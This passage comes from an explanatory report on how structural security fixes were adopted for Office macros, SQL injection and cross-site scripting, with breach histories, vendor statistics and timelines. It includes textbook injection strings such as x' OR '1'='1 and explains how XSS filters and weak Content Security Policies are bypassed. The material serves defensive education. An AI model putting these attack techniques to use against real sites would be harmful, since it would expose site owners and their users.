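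This last exception makes the fix less strict than Outlook's, which gave individual users no way to unblock a program. A criminal could still talk someone through the extra steps, and Ducklin predicted in February that some would try. But a document alone can no longer give the reader a working "Enable Content" button, and the extra effort seems to have made a big difference.

### How far macro attacks fell

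The most detailed figures come from Proofpoint, an email security vendor that counts campaigns, or batches of related malicious emails. Attackers' use of Office macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) reports that campaigns using any kind of macro were down by nearly 66% in 2022 and had "barely made an appearance" in early 2023.

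IBM (2024) found that spam carrying documents with such macros fell 93% in 2023, with almost none after late March. Data from Expel, a company that responds to intrusions, come closer to measuring harm than a count of emails does, because they cover incidents that could have led to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. SC Media's *Default macro blocking prompts ransomware attack changes* reports that the share of these incidents involving macros dropped from 55% in the first quarter of 2022 to 9% in the second.

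These companies all sell security products, and each can count only what it sees among its own customers. Their methods also differ, so the percentages cannot be combined. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a free change by Microsoft, and they all report a change in the same direction.

The timing is a bigger problem, because much of the fall came before July 27, 2022, when most subscribers began to receive the lasting version of the block. Netskope's *Microsoft’s Macro Reversal Invites a Resurgence of Office Malware* (2022) shows that Office documents made up 35% of the malware the company detected in mid-2021, more than 25% for most of the second half of that year, and under 15% after February 2022. The decline may therefore have begun before Microsoft announced the new default.

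Part of the explanation is probably that Microsoft began disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default in October 2021. Microsoft had kept this older macro language for compatibility, and attackers had taken it up. NCSC Ireland's *TTP Advisory* (2022), from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, says attackers were changing their methods "almost certainly" because of the October change. Some criminals may also have switched early when they learned in February that the newer language would be blocked by default too. The block on the newer language better explains why macro attacks stayed rare. Netskope expected attackers to return to macros after the July rollback, but Proofpoint and IBM found that attackers had largely abandoned macros by the following spring.

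### What replaced them

Criminals kept sending malicious email. As macro attacks fell in the months to June 2022, Proofpoint saw a 175% rise in campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files such as archives, The Record reported. Computer Weekly (2022) reported about 70 campaigns using containers in October 2021 and close to 200 in June 2022. One kind of container, the disk image, opens in Windows like a separate disk. Files inside a container often lacked the Mark of the Web, so Office did not block their macros. Containers could also deliver a harmful program directly, without a macro.

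None of these replacements lasted as long as macros had. Microsoft partly fixed the problem with disk images in November 2022, and by 2023 the main type of disk image made up only 3% of the malicious containers and archives that IBM saw. Criminals then turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose documents could contain other files. Large campaigns ran for about three months, and very little of this activity remained after March 2023. Microsoft began blocking dangerous types of embedded file in April.

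These routes were easier to close because few people used them for legitimate work. IBM observes that hardly anyone has a good reason to email a disk image, so filters can treat one as suspicious. By the end of 2023 attackers were relying more on links, either in the message or in an attached PDF. Companies cannot block all links and PDFs, much as they could not block Word documents, because people need them for work.

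Some attackers also went back to exploiting programming errors. In 2023, the error IBM saw exploited most often was a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had fixed in November 2017. This attack works only on computers that haven't been updated in years, whereas macros had worked almost everywhere. *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (Computer Weekly, 2023) reports Proofpoint's view that criminals had found no reliable, consistent alternative to macros.

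Macro attacks therefore appear to have been contained by 2023, but it is much less clear that victims of email attacks were better off overall. IBM traced several infections in 2023 to a group that had switched to links and PDFs, and infections with the same malware had led to ransomware attacks.

### The five dates

| Date | Office macros |
|---|---|
| First public demonstration | December 1994, with Joel McNamara's test viruses |
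| First mass harm | March 1999, with Melissa (Concept was widespread by 1996 but did little damage) |
| Structural fix available | March 2016, as an administrator's option in Office 2016 |
| Structural fix on by default | July 2022 for most subscribers on Windows, January 2023 for the slowest business customers |
| Measured fall in harm | 2022 and 2023, in security companies' own counts |

Microsoft made the block the default 27 years after Concept and six years after offering it to administrators. For attached programs, the gap between offering a block and making it the default was about one year.

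The third date is open to dispute, because administrators of Office 2010 and 2013 could already disable all macros or only unsigned ones. An organisation willing to sign its own macros could therefore have blocked those from outsiders well before 2016. The option introduced that year was the first to treat documents from the internet differently from those inside the company, which made blocking outside macros practical for organisations that relied on unsigned ones. An earlier date would make the wait for a secure default even longer.

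## SQL injection in web applications

Microsoft contained macros by changing a few of its own products. No company could do the same for SQL injection, because the mistake behind it is in the code of individual websites, and each site's programmers had to correct it. In other ways it should have been the easiest of the four cases to fix. Many programmers had a complete remedy before anyone published the attack, and using it did not make their sites less useful to visitors.

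### How a surname becomes a command

SQL is the language that programs use to give commands to most databases. A website that lets visitors look up students by surname might send its database this query:

```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE lname = 'Smith'
```

The query selects every record in the table "students" where the surname is Smith. The database uses the quotation marks to tell where the surname begins and ends. The programmer cannot know which name a visitor will enter, so the obvious method is to write the rest of the query in advance and have the program paste the visitor's text between the quotation marks.

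This can go wrong without any attacker. If a visitor searches for O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and cannot make sense of the letters after it. In the standard teaching example, the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the program assembles this query:

```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE lname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The apostrophe after the x ends the surname, so what follows is part of the command. The database looks for records where the surname is x or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the visitor receives the whole table. The database ran the command correctly, because it received a single string with no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

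With a parameterised query, the program sends the two separately. The command contains a placeholder where the surname will go:

```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE lname = ?
```

The database first works out the structure of this command, which has one table, one condition and one value still to be supplied. It then uses the visitor's text only as that value. If the visitor types the same 12 characters as before, the database looks for a student whose surname is `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. A search for O'Brien now works too.

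A placeholder can stand only for a value, though. If a site lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the programmer cannot use a placeholder for the column's name and has to check the name against a list of permitted ones. Pasting the name into the query without this check allows SQL injection, even if every other query on the site is safe.

### The fix came before the attack

Microsoft released ODBC, a standard way for programs to communicate with databases, in 1992. Sun released JDBC, its counterpart for the Java language, in early 1997. Both let a program prepare a query with placeholders and supply the values afterwards. Speed was a large part of the appeal, since a database could work out a query's structure once and run it many times. Security was largely a by-product, as it was with the telephone network's separate signalling channel.

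The attack became public on December 25, 1998, when issue 54 of the online hacker magazine Phrack published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998). The article described websites that used Microsoft's database, SQL Server 6.5, which accepted several commands at once, so a visitor could add their own command to the website's. The visitor needed no password, because the website had already logged in. In the article's sample code, the website had logged in as the database's administrator, which made it a confused deputy with every privilege available.

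A colleague had reported this to Microsoft, and according to rain.forest.puppy the company replied that it was not a problem. The Phrack article that described the attack also explained how to prevent it. It recommended doubling every apostrophe, so that the database would read it as part of the value, and checking that numeric inputs were numbers. It said the best option was a structural fix, which was to store the commands on the database server and pass visitors' input to them as parameters.

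A very large group of programmers could not easily use parameters at first. They built websites with the popular combination of the PHP language and MySQL, a free database, and PHP's original functions for MySQL did not support parameters. PHP 5 added functions that did in July 2004, and PHP 7 removed the old ones in December 2015.

### Why programmers kept pasting text into queries

Many programmers had learned to paste user input into their queries. With ordinary surnames, both kinds of query return the same results, so testing a site gave a beginner no reason to change. eWeek's column *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection* admits to the same practice and asks "who knew at the time?" By June 2003, the US Federal Trade Commission thought companies ought to know about SQL injection, and its complaint against the clothing company Guess treated it as a commonly known attack.

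Tutorials continued to teach the unsafe method. In 2017 Tommi Unruh, Bhargava Shastry and colleagues took code vulnerable to SQL injection or cross-site scripting from popular PHP tutorials and searched 64,415 projects on GitHub for close matches. They found 117 vulnerabilities, which is few for so many projects, but the search could only find code that closely resembled a handful of examples.

PHP tried to protect beginners with a feature called magic quotes, which was on by default in PHP 4. It put a backslash before every apostrophe and quotation mark that a visitor submitted, so that the database would read the character as part of the value. This was a partial fix, and the Phrack article had already described its main weakness. Queries do not put quotation marks around numbers, so where the program expected a number, an attacker could add a command without using an apostrophe. One of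 Microsoft's tools, which doubled apostrophes, had the same weakness.

Magic quotes also damaged harmless data. PHP could not distinguish input bound for a database from other input, so it altered all of it, and O'Brien could appear on a web page as O\'Brien. Some programmers removed the backslashes. Others could not rely on them, because whoever ran the server could turn the feature off. From 2009, PHP's developers advised against using magic quotes, and they removed the feature in March 2012. Programs that had depended on it lost that protection when their owners upgraded PHP.

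Companies that did not want to rewrite their code could put a filter called a web application firewall in front of the website. Payment-card rules accepted one as an alternative to reviewing the code. But the same SQL command can be written in many ways, so attackers can disguise theirs, though they seldom had to. In *Quo Vadis?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda collected published attack text for 2,632 SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws reported up to 2009, and found no signs of disguise, such as encoded quotation marks, in most of it. The disguised share grew slightly for SQL injection, which may mean that developers were starting to add defences, though inadequate ones.

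Old code is a problem even for organisations that have stopped writing unsafe queries. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on scans of 1.6 million applications by the security company Veracode. It reports that 82% of organisations had flaws left open for more than a year, up from 74% in 2025. Most of the worst ones were in open-source and other third-party components. The figures cover every kind of flaw, so they show how slowly organisations repair software in general, not how much SQL injection remains.

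### Making the safe form the easy one

Scholte and colleagues concluded that, despite years of awareness campaigns, developers were still either unaware of these flaws or unable to prevent them. They called for languages and platforms that make applications secure by design.

Something like this was already happening, mostly for other reasons. In the mid-2000s many programmers began using frameworks, which supply the common parts of a website ready-made. Ruby on Rails appeared in 2004 and Django, for the Python language, in 2005. Both included an object-relational mapper, a library that lets programmers work with database records as objects in the programming language they are using. In Django, the student search might be written as `Student.objects.filter(lname=name)`. The mapper writes the SQL and handles the visitor's text separately as a value.

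Programmers adopted mappers largely because they saved work. Even those who had never heard of SQL injection got the protection, and losing it took extra effort. Mappers still let people write their own SQL for complicated queries, and the mappers themselves can contain mistakes. Django's developers fixed an SQL injection flaw in Django's mapper in November 2025.

David C attributes the decline of SQL injection to "better defaults and better approaches" that followed a decade of breaches. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much frameworks contributed, since companies were also testing their sites more and facing penalties for losing data.

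### Four breaches

CardSystems Solutions processed card payments for American merchants. In September 2004 an intruder used SQL injection on the company's website to install programs that collected card data from its network. The breach, which became public in June 2005, exposed as many as 40 million card accounts. Visa and American Express said they would stop doing business with CardSystems, and another company bought it before the end of the year. The Federal Trade Commission later required outside security audits every two years for 20 years.

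Heartland Payment Systems, a larger processor, lost far more in a similar way. Attackers used SQL injection to get into its corporate network in late 2007, then reached its payment system and stole data on about 130 million cards. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, and it cost the company about $140 million. One of the attackers, Albert Gonzalez, received a 20-year prison sentence.

In October 2015 an attacker used SQL injection on old web pages belonging to the British telecoms company TalkTalk and obtained the personal data of 156,959 customers, including bank details for 15,656 of them. TalkTalk had acquired the pages in 2009 with another company's British business. The UK's data protection regulator found that TalkTalk had not known the pages were still online and had missed two earlier SQL injection attacks in 2015. It fined the company £400,000. TalkTalk estimated its own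 costs at about £60 million and said it had lost 95,000 customers because of the attack.

The fourth breach involved MOVEit Transfer, a program made by Progress Software that thousands of organisations had bought to exchange sensitive files. In late May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting an SQL injection flaw that Progress did not know about. Progress released a fix within days, but the group had already copied files from many customers and then demanded payment for not publishing them. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people.

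CardSystems, Heartland and TalkTalk could each have prevented their breach by correcting their own code, but MOVEit's customers depended on the vendor to correct the program. Many of the people whose data Cl0p took had never heard of MOVEit.

### Has SQL injection become rare?

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". Public records of software flaws appear at first to contradict this. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs CVE, the main public catalogue of these flaws, and CWE, a companion list that sorts them by type.

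Scholte and colleagues found 4,810 SQL injection flaws in the CVE data for 1998 to 2009. They had expected reports to rise as attackers learned the technique and then fall as developers responded. Reports did rise steeply between 2004 and 2006, but by 2009 they had not fallen significantly. But the flaws were increasingly found in less popular software. Only 328 of the 3,021 affected applications were well known enough that they or their makers had a Wikipedia article.

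Helme's *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA* counts 3,758 SQL injection flaws and 7,303 cross-site scripting flaws in MITRE's data for the year to June 2025. GCVE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a running total of 28,932 SQL injection flaws, six times the number recorded by 2009.

But people now report far more flaws of every kind. The catalogue received about as many in that one year as in the whole period to 2009, roughly 39,000 in each. SQL injection's share fell from about 13% to just under 10%. The news site The Stack points out that a high count can also mean that more people are looking, or that a company has a good programme for finding flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes some of the growth to changes in how flaws are classified.

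A more serious problem is that the claim is about websites, while CVE mainly covers distributed software. The MOVEit flaw added one entry to the count, but a flaw in code that a company wrote for its own site normally gets none, so the breaches at CardSystems, Heartland and TalkTalk would have added nothing.

The best measure would be the share of websites with at least one SQL injection flaw each year. Dark Reading's *The Long Road to Secure Applications* (2013) reports that Veracode found the flaw in 32% of the web applications it tested between early 2011 and mid-2012. An earlier decline had stalled. For recent years, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact, and cross-site scripting as high in frequency and low in impact. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, had data on 2.8 million applications.

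Among serious flaws, though, SQL injection is still prominent. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) covers the company's 2025 tests for hundreds of organisations. SQL injection made up 37% of the critical and high-severity flaws in their public web applications, more than any other type. In internal applications it made up 24%, and prompt injection already made up 4%. These shares of the flaws found don't measure how many sites had each flaw, so SQL injection could be the most common severe flaw and still be rare across all websites.

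The difference in numbers between the two flaws is clearer in WordPress, widely used software for running websites. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 729 cross-site scripting flaws and 109 SQL injection flaws for the third quarter of 2025. Even tools made to find such flaws can contain them. In July 2026, *CVE-2026-8339* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, recorded an SQL injection flaw in Coverity Connect, part of one such tool. An attacker with an account could use the flaw to read the whole database.

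David C is therefore probably right that most websites no longer have the flaw, but none of these figures shows a peak in 2010. The word "rarely" also seems too strong, because SQL injection was the most common severe flaw in Edgescan's tests.

### What the rankings measure

Two rankings that people often use in place of evidence about these flaws appeared to disagree in 2025. Injection fell from third to fifth in OWASP's top ten, while SQL injection rose from third to second, behind cross-site scripting, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

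OWASP's injection category combines 38 types of weakness, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, so readers can infer little about either one from its rank. The category can also drop in the ranking because another has risen. OWASP counts an application once for each type of weakness, whether it has four instances or 4,000. It acknowledges that its data is mostly limited to what automated tools can detect, and it chooses two of the ten categories by surveying practitioners.

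MITRE's list rests on CVE entries. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the score for each type of flaw is

score = *F* × *S* × 100

where *F* is frequency and *S* is average severity. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, set by the lowest and highest values in that year's data. Cross-site scripting had the most entries, so its *F* was 1, while SQL injection had about half as many and an *F* of about 0.5. Because the scale is relative, halving the number of flaws of every type would leave all the scores unchanged. The list can show which mistakes are common compared with others, but not whether software is becoming safer. A flaw in an obscure plug-in also adds as much to the frequency as one in MOVEit.

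The score also does not account for whether anyone has exploited a flaw. MITRE lists that separately, using a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue included only four of the SQL injection flaws in the 2025 data, or about one in 940. For a related type of flaw, in which input becomes a command to the operating system, it included 20 of 748, or about one in 37. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks types of flaw by known exploitation, places cross-site scripting tenth and does not include SQL injection. The catalogue misses attacks that nobody has reported, but it suggests that most recorded SQL injection flaws never lead to serious harm.

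Helme shows that cross-site scripting has been in the top four of every edition of MITRE's main list since 2010. Helme's company sells a service that defends against it, but anyone can check the rankings.

### The five dates

| Date | SQL injection |
|---|---|
| First public demonstration | December 1998, in Phrack |
| First mass harm | 2004 and 2005, with the CardSystems breach |
| Structural fix available | 1992 in ODBC and 1997 in JDBC, but 2004 for PHP with MySQL |
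| Structural fix on by default | No single date; from about 2004, as programmers adopted frameworks with mappers |
| Measured fall in harm | No firm date; Veracode still found the flaw in 32% of web applications in 2011 and 2012, and OWASP rated it low in frequency by 2025 |

The fourth date is the least certain because programmers get the protection by default only if they use a framework. Databases still accept queries that a program assembles by pasting in text. They cannot simply reject such queries, because a finished query looks the same whether a programmer wrote all of it or a visitor supplied part.

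## Cross-site scripting on the early and the modern web

Cross-site scripting (XSS) has been harder to contain than SQL injection, although programmers have known about both flaws for about the same length of time. This is largely because a visitor's text can appear in several kinds of place on a web page, and text that is safe in one can be dangerous in another. In a database query, the visitor's text nearly always belongs in the same kind of place, so one remedy covers almost every case.

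### How a comment becomes a program

A web page reaches the browser as text written in HTML, a language that mixes the words to display with tags, which are instructions in angle brackets. In this line, one pair of tags marks a paragraph and another puts a word in bold:

```
<p>What a <b>great</b> photo</p>
```

The `<script>` tag marks what follows as a program for the browser to run, usually written in JavaScript. If a site inserts a comment containing this tag into a page unchanged, the browser of everyone who opens the page runs the commenter's program. Like the database in SQL injection, the browser cannot distinguish what the site's programmers wrote from what a user supplied.

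Such a program is powerful because of how logins work. When someone logs in, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each request to identify the user. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages. But the script in the comment is part of the site's own page, so the browser becomes another confused deputy and lets the script read what the visitor can read there and do what the visitor can do, such as send messages.

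The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, issued on February 2, 2000, brought the problem to wide attention. It notes that discussion sites had long guarded against programs in messages, but far fewer sites had considered the same risk in pages that repeat what a visitor has just submitted, such as a search page that displays the search term. An attacker could hide a program in a link's address, and when someone clicked the link, the site would send the program back to them inside its own page. Developers overlooked this because they saw no reason for visitors to attack themselves.

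The center had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Two days later, *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory* (Hollebeek, 2000) listed misconceptions in the press coverage. The first was that cross-site scripting was a single bug. Each vulnerable page had its own mistake, which its developers had to find and correct.

### What sites and visitors gained

According to the advisory, turning off scripts would protect users the most, but many would lose functions they needed. Users who left scripts on could only be careful about which links they followed. The advisory described both measures as incomplete solutions and stated that developers would have to correct their pages.

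Scripts then became much harder to give up. Gmail and Google Maps, launched in 2004 and 2005, depended on them. Sites also loaded scripts from other companies to show advertisements, count visitors and take payments. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined sites that gave browsers a list of outside sources to trust, and found that the median list had 12 entries and the longest had 512. A script from any of these sources runs with the same rights as the site's own.

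Sites also had a reason to accept more than plain text from their users. MySpace, the most popular social network of the mid-2000s, appealed to members partly because they could use their own HTML to change the colours of their profiles and add pictures and music.

### The Samy worm

Shortly after midnight on October 4, 2005, a 19-year-old named Samy Kamkar released a worm from his MySpace profile. According to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, when a member viewed the profile, a hidden program added Kamkar to that member's friends and wrote "... and Samy is my hero" on the member's profile. It also copied itself there, so the next visitor spread it further.

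Thirteen hours after the release, Kamkar had more than 2,500 new friends. By his own account, he had over a million friend requests within about 20 hours, which means the worm had reached about 3% of MySpace's 32 million members. MySpace had to take the site offline to remove it. The worm stole nothing, but it could have read private messages as easily as it added a friend. Kamkar pleaded guilty to a computer crime in 2007 and received probation and community service.

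MySpace filtered out script tags and other code it knew to be dangerous, but Kamkar found forms of such code that the filter missed and some browsers still ran.

### Filtering and escaping by hand

A filter of this kind removes or rejects anything in a visitor's submission that resembles a program. HTML offers many ways to start a program, and browsers try to interpret badly written HTML instead of rejecting it, so the filter's author has to anticipate how every browser will handle every oddity. The center had warned in 2000 that removing dangerous characters from input "leaves a number of risks unaddressed." It advised developers to decide which characters to allow and to check the text when producing the page.

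Escaping is a better method because it keeps the visitor's text and changes how the browser interprets it. The site replaces each opening angle bracket with the code `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket but does not treat as the start of a tag. This is a structural fix for comments shown in the ordinary text of a page, because a script tag in a comment then appears on the screen as harmless text.

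In other positions the site needs other rules:

| Where the visitor's text appears | What makes it safe |
|---|---|
| Between tags, as in a comment | Replace angle brackets and ampersands with codes |
| Inside a tag, such as a picture's description | Put the text in quotation marks and replace any quotation marks within it |
| As the address of a link | Allow only addresses that open a page |
| Inside one of the site's own scripts | Use JavaScript's escaping rules instead of HTML's |

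Links are a particular problem because some addresses make the browser run a program instead of opening a page, and such an address may contain no characters that ordinary escaping would change. The advisory called the subject complicated and referred developers to the CERT Coordination Center's guide, *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*.

Escaping by hand fails when a developer forgets it or picks the wrong rule, and a large site may have thousands of places where either can happen. Google's expertise did not prevent these mistakes. Weichselbaum and Ross (2016) report that the company paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million in two years for finding XSS flaws in its applications.

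### Browser filters, added and withdrawn

Browser makers tried to protect visitors without waiting for websites to fix their flaws. Microsoft built an XSS filter into Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, and Google added one to Chrome the following year. The filters compared each request with the page that came back. If a script in the page also appeared in the request, it had probably come from a malicious link, and the browser blocked it.

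This could not have stopped the Samy worm, because the worm's code was stored on MySpace and did not appear in the visitor's request. Attackers also found ways to disguise a script so that the two copies no longer matched. The filters created new risks too. An attacker could copy one of the site's own scripts into a link, and the browser would then disable the real script, even if it served a security purpose. In 2010 researchers showed that Internet Explorer's filter, which altered suspicious pages, could introduce an XSS flaw into a page that had none.

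Microsoft announced in July 2018 that it was removing the filter from its Edge browser, and Google removed Chrome's in October 2019. Microsoft said newer standards such as Content Security Policy would protect its customers. There was already good evidence that Content Security Policy did not protect users on most sites.

### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a site sends to the browser with a page. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, dates it to 2010. The site lists the sources from which scripts may come, and the browser refuses to run any others. It also refuses scripts written directly into the page, as a script injected through a comment would be. The policy is a second line of defence if a developer fails to escape user input.

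But most sites had written many of their own scripts directly into their pages. They could either move all of these to separate files or add an exception called "unsafe-inline", which lets the attacker's scripts run as well.

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched about 106 billion pages in the company's search index, found 26,011 different policies and automatically checked whether an attacker could get around each one.

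| Policies | Number | Gave no real protection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| In force and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Of these, without obvious errors such as "unsafe-inline" | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Most of the failures came from "unsafe-inline", which 87.63% of the policies in the second row allowed without a safeguard. The last row is stronger evidence against the idea itself, because those sites had tried to do it properly. Many had approved a source that also hosted something an attacker could misuse. Of the 15 sources most often approved for scripts, 14 had this problem, and several belonged to Google. A site's developers could hardly have known about a problem on another company's servers, let alone fixed it.

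Of the roughly 1.7 million sites with a policy, 99.34% got no benefit from it against XSS. This is less informative than the per-policy figure, because about a million of those sites used one of five e-commerce systems and had little control over their policy. The automated checks could miss weaknesses, so the true failure rates were probably higher.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the list of sources with a one-time token. The site generates a new random token each time it sends a page, and attaches it to the policy and to each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry the token. Someone who hides a script in a comment cannot predict the token, so the defence no longer depends on which outside servers are safe. But developers have to attach the token to every legitimate script, and the token does not help if one of those scripts handles a stranger's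 text unsafely.

Policies have since become much more common, but most are still weak. According to *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey, adoption rose from 18.5% to 21.9% in a year. About 92% of the policies with rules for scripts included "unsafe-inline", and about 20% used tokens. The 92% figure overstates the weakness somewhat, because modern browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a token is present, and some sites include it only for old browsers.

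Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found policies on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded on June 13, 2026, and "unsafe-inline" in 46.8% of them. This is lower than HTTP Archive's figure partly because it includes policies that have nothing to do with scripts. Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring such policies, argues that keeping the exception is rational for many sites. To remove it, they would have to identify every script on every page, and a mistake could break the page.

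### Templates that escape automatically

A template is a page with gaps that a program fills in for each visitor. Older template systems inserted text unchanged, and developers had to remember to escape it. Newer ones escape everything unless the developer marks a value as safe. Django began doing this in version 1.0 in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in version 3 in 2010, several years after both had made safe database queries the easy choice. React, a popular JavaScript library released in 2013, also escapes text by default.

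The simplest of these systems apply the same rule to every gap, which protects a comment but not a link or a script. More advanced ones choose the rule for each gap based on where it is in the page. Both stop protecting a value when a developer marks it as safe, which developers often do to allow bold text or links in users' comments. The site then needs a sanitizer, a program that keeps harmless formatting and removes everything else. A sanitizer has much the same problem as MySpace's filter, because a browser may interpret the HTML differently than the sanitizer did.

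Automatic escaping also spread unevenly. PHP, the language behind WordPress, does not escape the text it inserts into a page unless the programmer tells it to. That probably helps explain why XSS flaws far outnumber SQL injection flaws in WordPress software.

### Trusted Types and the Sanitizer API

In a modern page, scripts in the browser keep changing what the visitor sees, and they may insert text from the page's address or another source as HTML. Templates on the server cannot make that text safe if it never passes through them. Developers call this flaw DOM XSS, after the Document Object Model, the browser's internal model of the page.

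In 2019, Google proposed a defence called Trusted Types. Browsers have a limited number of functions that turn text into HTML or code. When a site turns on Trusted Types, these functions reject ordinary text and accept only a special type of value, which scripts can create only through conversion functions the site has approved. Developers can then concentrate on checking a few conversion functions instead of every line that changes the page.

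Trusted Types fails if an approved function lets everything through. It can also break a site, because older scripts and scripts from other companies often insert plain text. Browsers therefore cannot switch it on everywhere, so each site has to request it.

According to URIports' *Beyond script-src*, Chrome and Edge have supported Trusted Types since May 2020, Safari since September 2025 and Firefox since February 2026. Few sites use it. Report URI found 318 that required it, or 0.2% of those with a policy. HTTP Archive found a Trusted Types rule in about 12% of policies on mobile pages, but it was the same rule each time. Its reporting address refers to Android, so one company's pages may account for nearly all of these policies.

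The Sanitizer API is a newer browser feature that cleans untrusted HTML. Because the same browser cleans and displays the HTML, it interprets the HTML the same way in both steps. Firefox was the first browser to ship the standard version, in February 2026. Sites that support older browsers still need their own sanitizer.

### Google makes the safe way compulsory

The problem was unusually large at Google. In the 2023 slides *Modern security features for web apps*, Weichselbaum counts 1,376 public-facing applications, at least 16 template systems and dozens of sanitizers. Google concluded that training developers and searching for their mistakes would never be enough.

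*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google's engineers instead wrote safe versions of the functions that can cause XSS, along with templates that choose the right escaping rule for each position. If a developer uses an unsafe version, automated checks stop the program from building, and the error message points to the safe alternative. Anyone who needs the unsafe version has to get approval from security experts. Developers can tolerate these rules only because they rarely need an exception.

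In a 2024 overview, Google reported that hundreds of complex applications built this way had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Google Photos, which used the safe frameworks from the start, had never had an XSS report. Google also added the protections to older products, and XSS flaws in its core products fell by 90% in a decade. Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021) reported that Google had deployed Trusted Types on 130 services and had seen no DOM XSS in them since.

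These are Google's own figures and count only reported flaws, but Google pays outsiders to find flaws, which means many people were looking. According to Report URI, XSS fell from 30% of those payments in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and all the remaining XSS reports concerned products without Trusted Types. Weichselbaum's slides put the 2018 share at 35.6%. The share could have fallen because payments for other flaws grew, but a drop this large fits the other evidence.

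In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Google said that upkeep takes about a dozen full-time security engineers, who maintain the shared code and review exceptions. That seems low for a company of Google's size, but it excludes the initial work of building the frameworks and converting old products.

### Contained in some places

Google could impose these rules because most of its developers work in one shared collection of code, and it controls the tools that build programs from that code. Nobody has that power over the web as a whole. Report URI's survey data show how much such control matters. The number of surveyed sites using encrypted connections rose from 62,043 in 2015 to 658,038 in 2026, partly because browser makers and hosting companies could switch encryption on for many sites at once. Protections that need continuing work on each site have lagged behind.

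XSS therefore appears to be contained in Google's hardened applications but not on the web in general. In the description of a conference talk, Google (2025) still called it the dominant class of bugs that attackers exploit on the web. In October 2023, for example, the spy group Winter Vivern used an XSS flaw in Roundcube, a program for reading email in a browser, to attack European governments. Opening a message was enough to let the attackers' script copy the emails in the victim's account.

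XSS also shows that a structural fix can have several parts. Escaping, sanitizing and Trusted Types each block a different route of attack, and a site that misses one is still exposed to attacks by that route. Preventing SQL injection required programmers to adopt one habit, but the makers of browsers, languages and frameworks had to build the parts of the XSS fix separately. The last major browser began to support Trusted Types 26 years after the advisory.

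### The five dates

| Date | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|
| First public demonstration | February 2000, with the CERT advisory; discussion sites already knew of one form |
| First mass harm | October 2005, with the Samy worm, which spread widely but did little damage |
| Structural fix available | Escaping by hand by 2000; automatic escaping by 2008; Trusted Types in May 2020 for browser-side flaws |
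| Structural fix on by default | 2008 in Django and 2010 in Rails; no date for the web as a whole, since sites must still request Trusted Types |
| Measured fall in harm | A 90% fall in flaws in Google's core products in the decade to 2024; no comparable figure for other sites |

The last row counts flaws, not people harmed, so even Google's 90% is only an indirect measure of how much safer its users became.

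## What forced the fixes, and how long each took

The table below gives the dates for all four cases. Several are open to dispute, so it uses one date for each and rounds the intervals to whole years.

| | Email attachments | Office macros | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | 1999 at the latest | December 1994 | December 1998 | February 2000 |
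| First mass harm | May 2000 | March 1999 | September 2004 | October 2005 |
| Structural fix available | June 2000 | March 2016 | 1992 | 2000 |
| Structural fix on by default | 2001, in Outlook 2002 | July 2022 | About 2004, in frameworks | 2008, in Django |
| Measured fall in harm | No count; probably late 2000s | 2022 and 2023 | No firm date; low frequency by 2025 | Decade to 2024, at Google only |
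| **Years from demonstration to mass harm** | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Years from mass harm to fix** | Under 1 | 17 | Fix came 12 years earlier | Fix came 6 years earlier |
| **Years from fix to default** | 1 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| **Years from demonstration to default** | 2 | 28 | 6 | 8 |

The time between a fix and its adoption as the default ranges from about one year for email attachments to 12 years for SQL injection. The average is just under seven years, but it is not much use for predicting another case because an equally reasonable choice of dates can change an interval by decades.

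### How much depends on the choice of dates

| Case | A different way of counting | Years from fix to default |
|---|---|---|
| Email attachments | The fix was to disable the part of Windows that runs VBScript files, which users could do in May 2000 | 26 so far |
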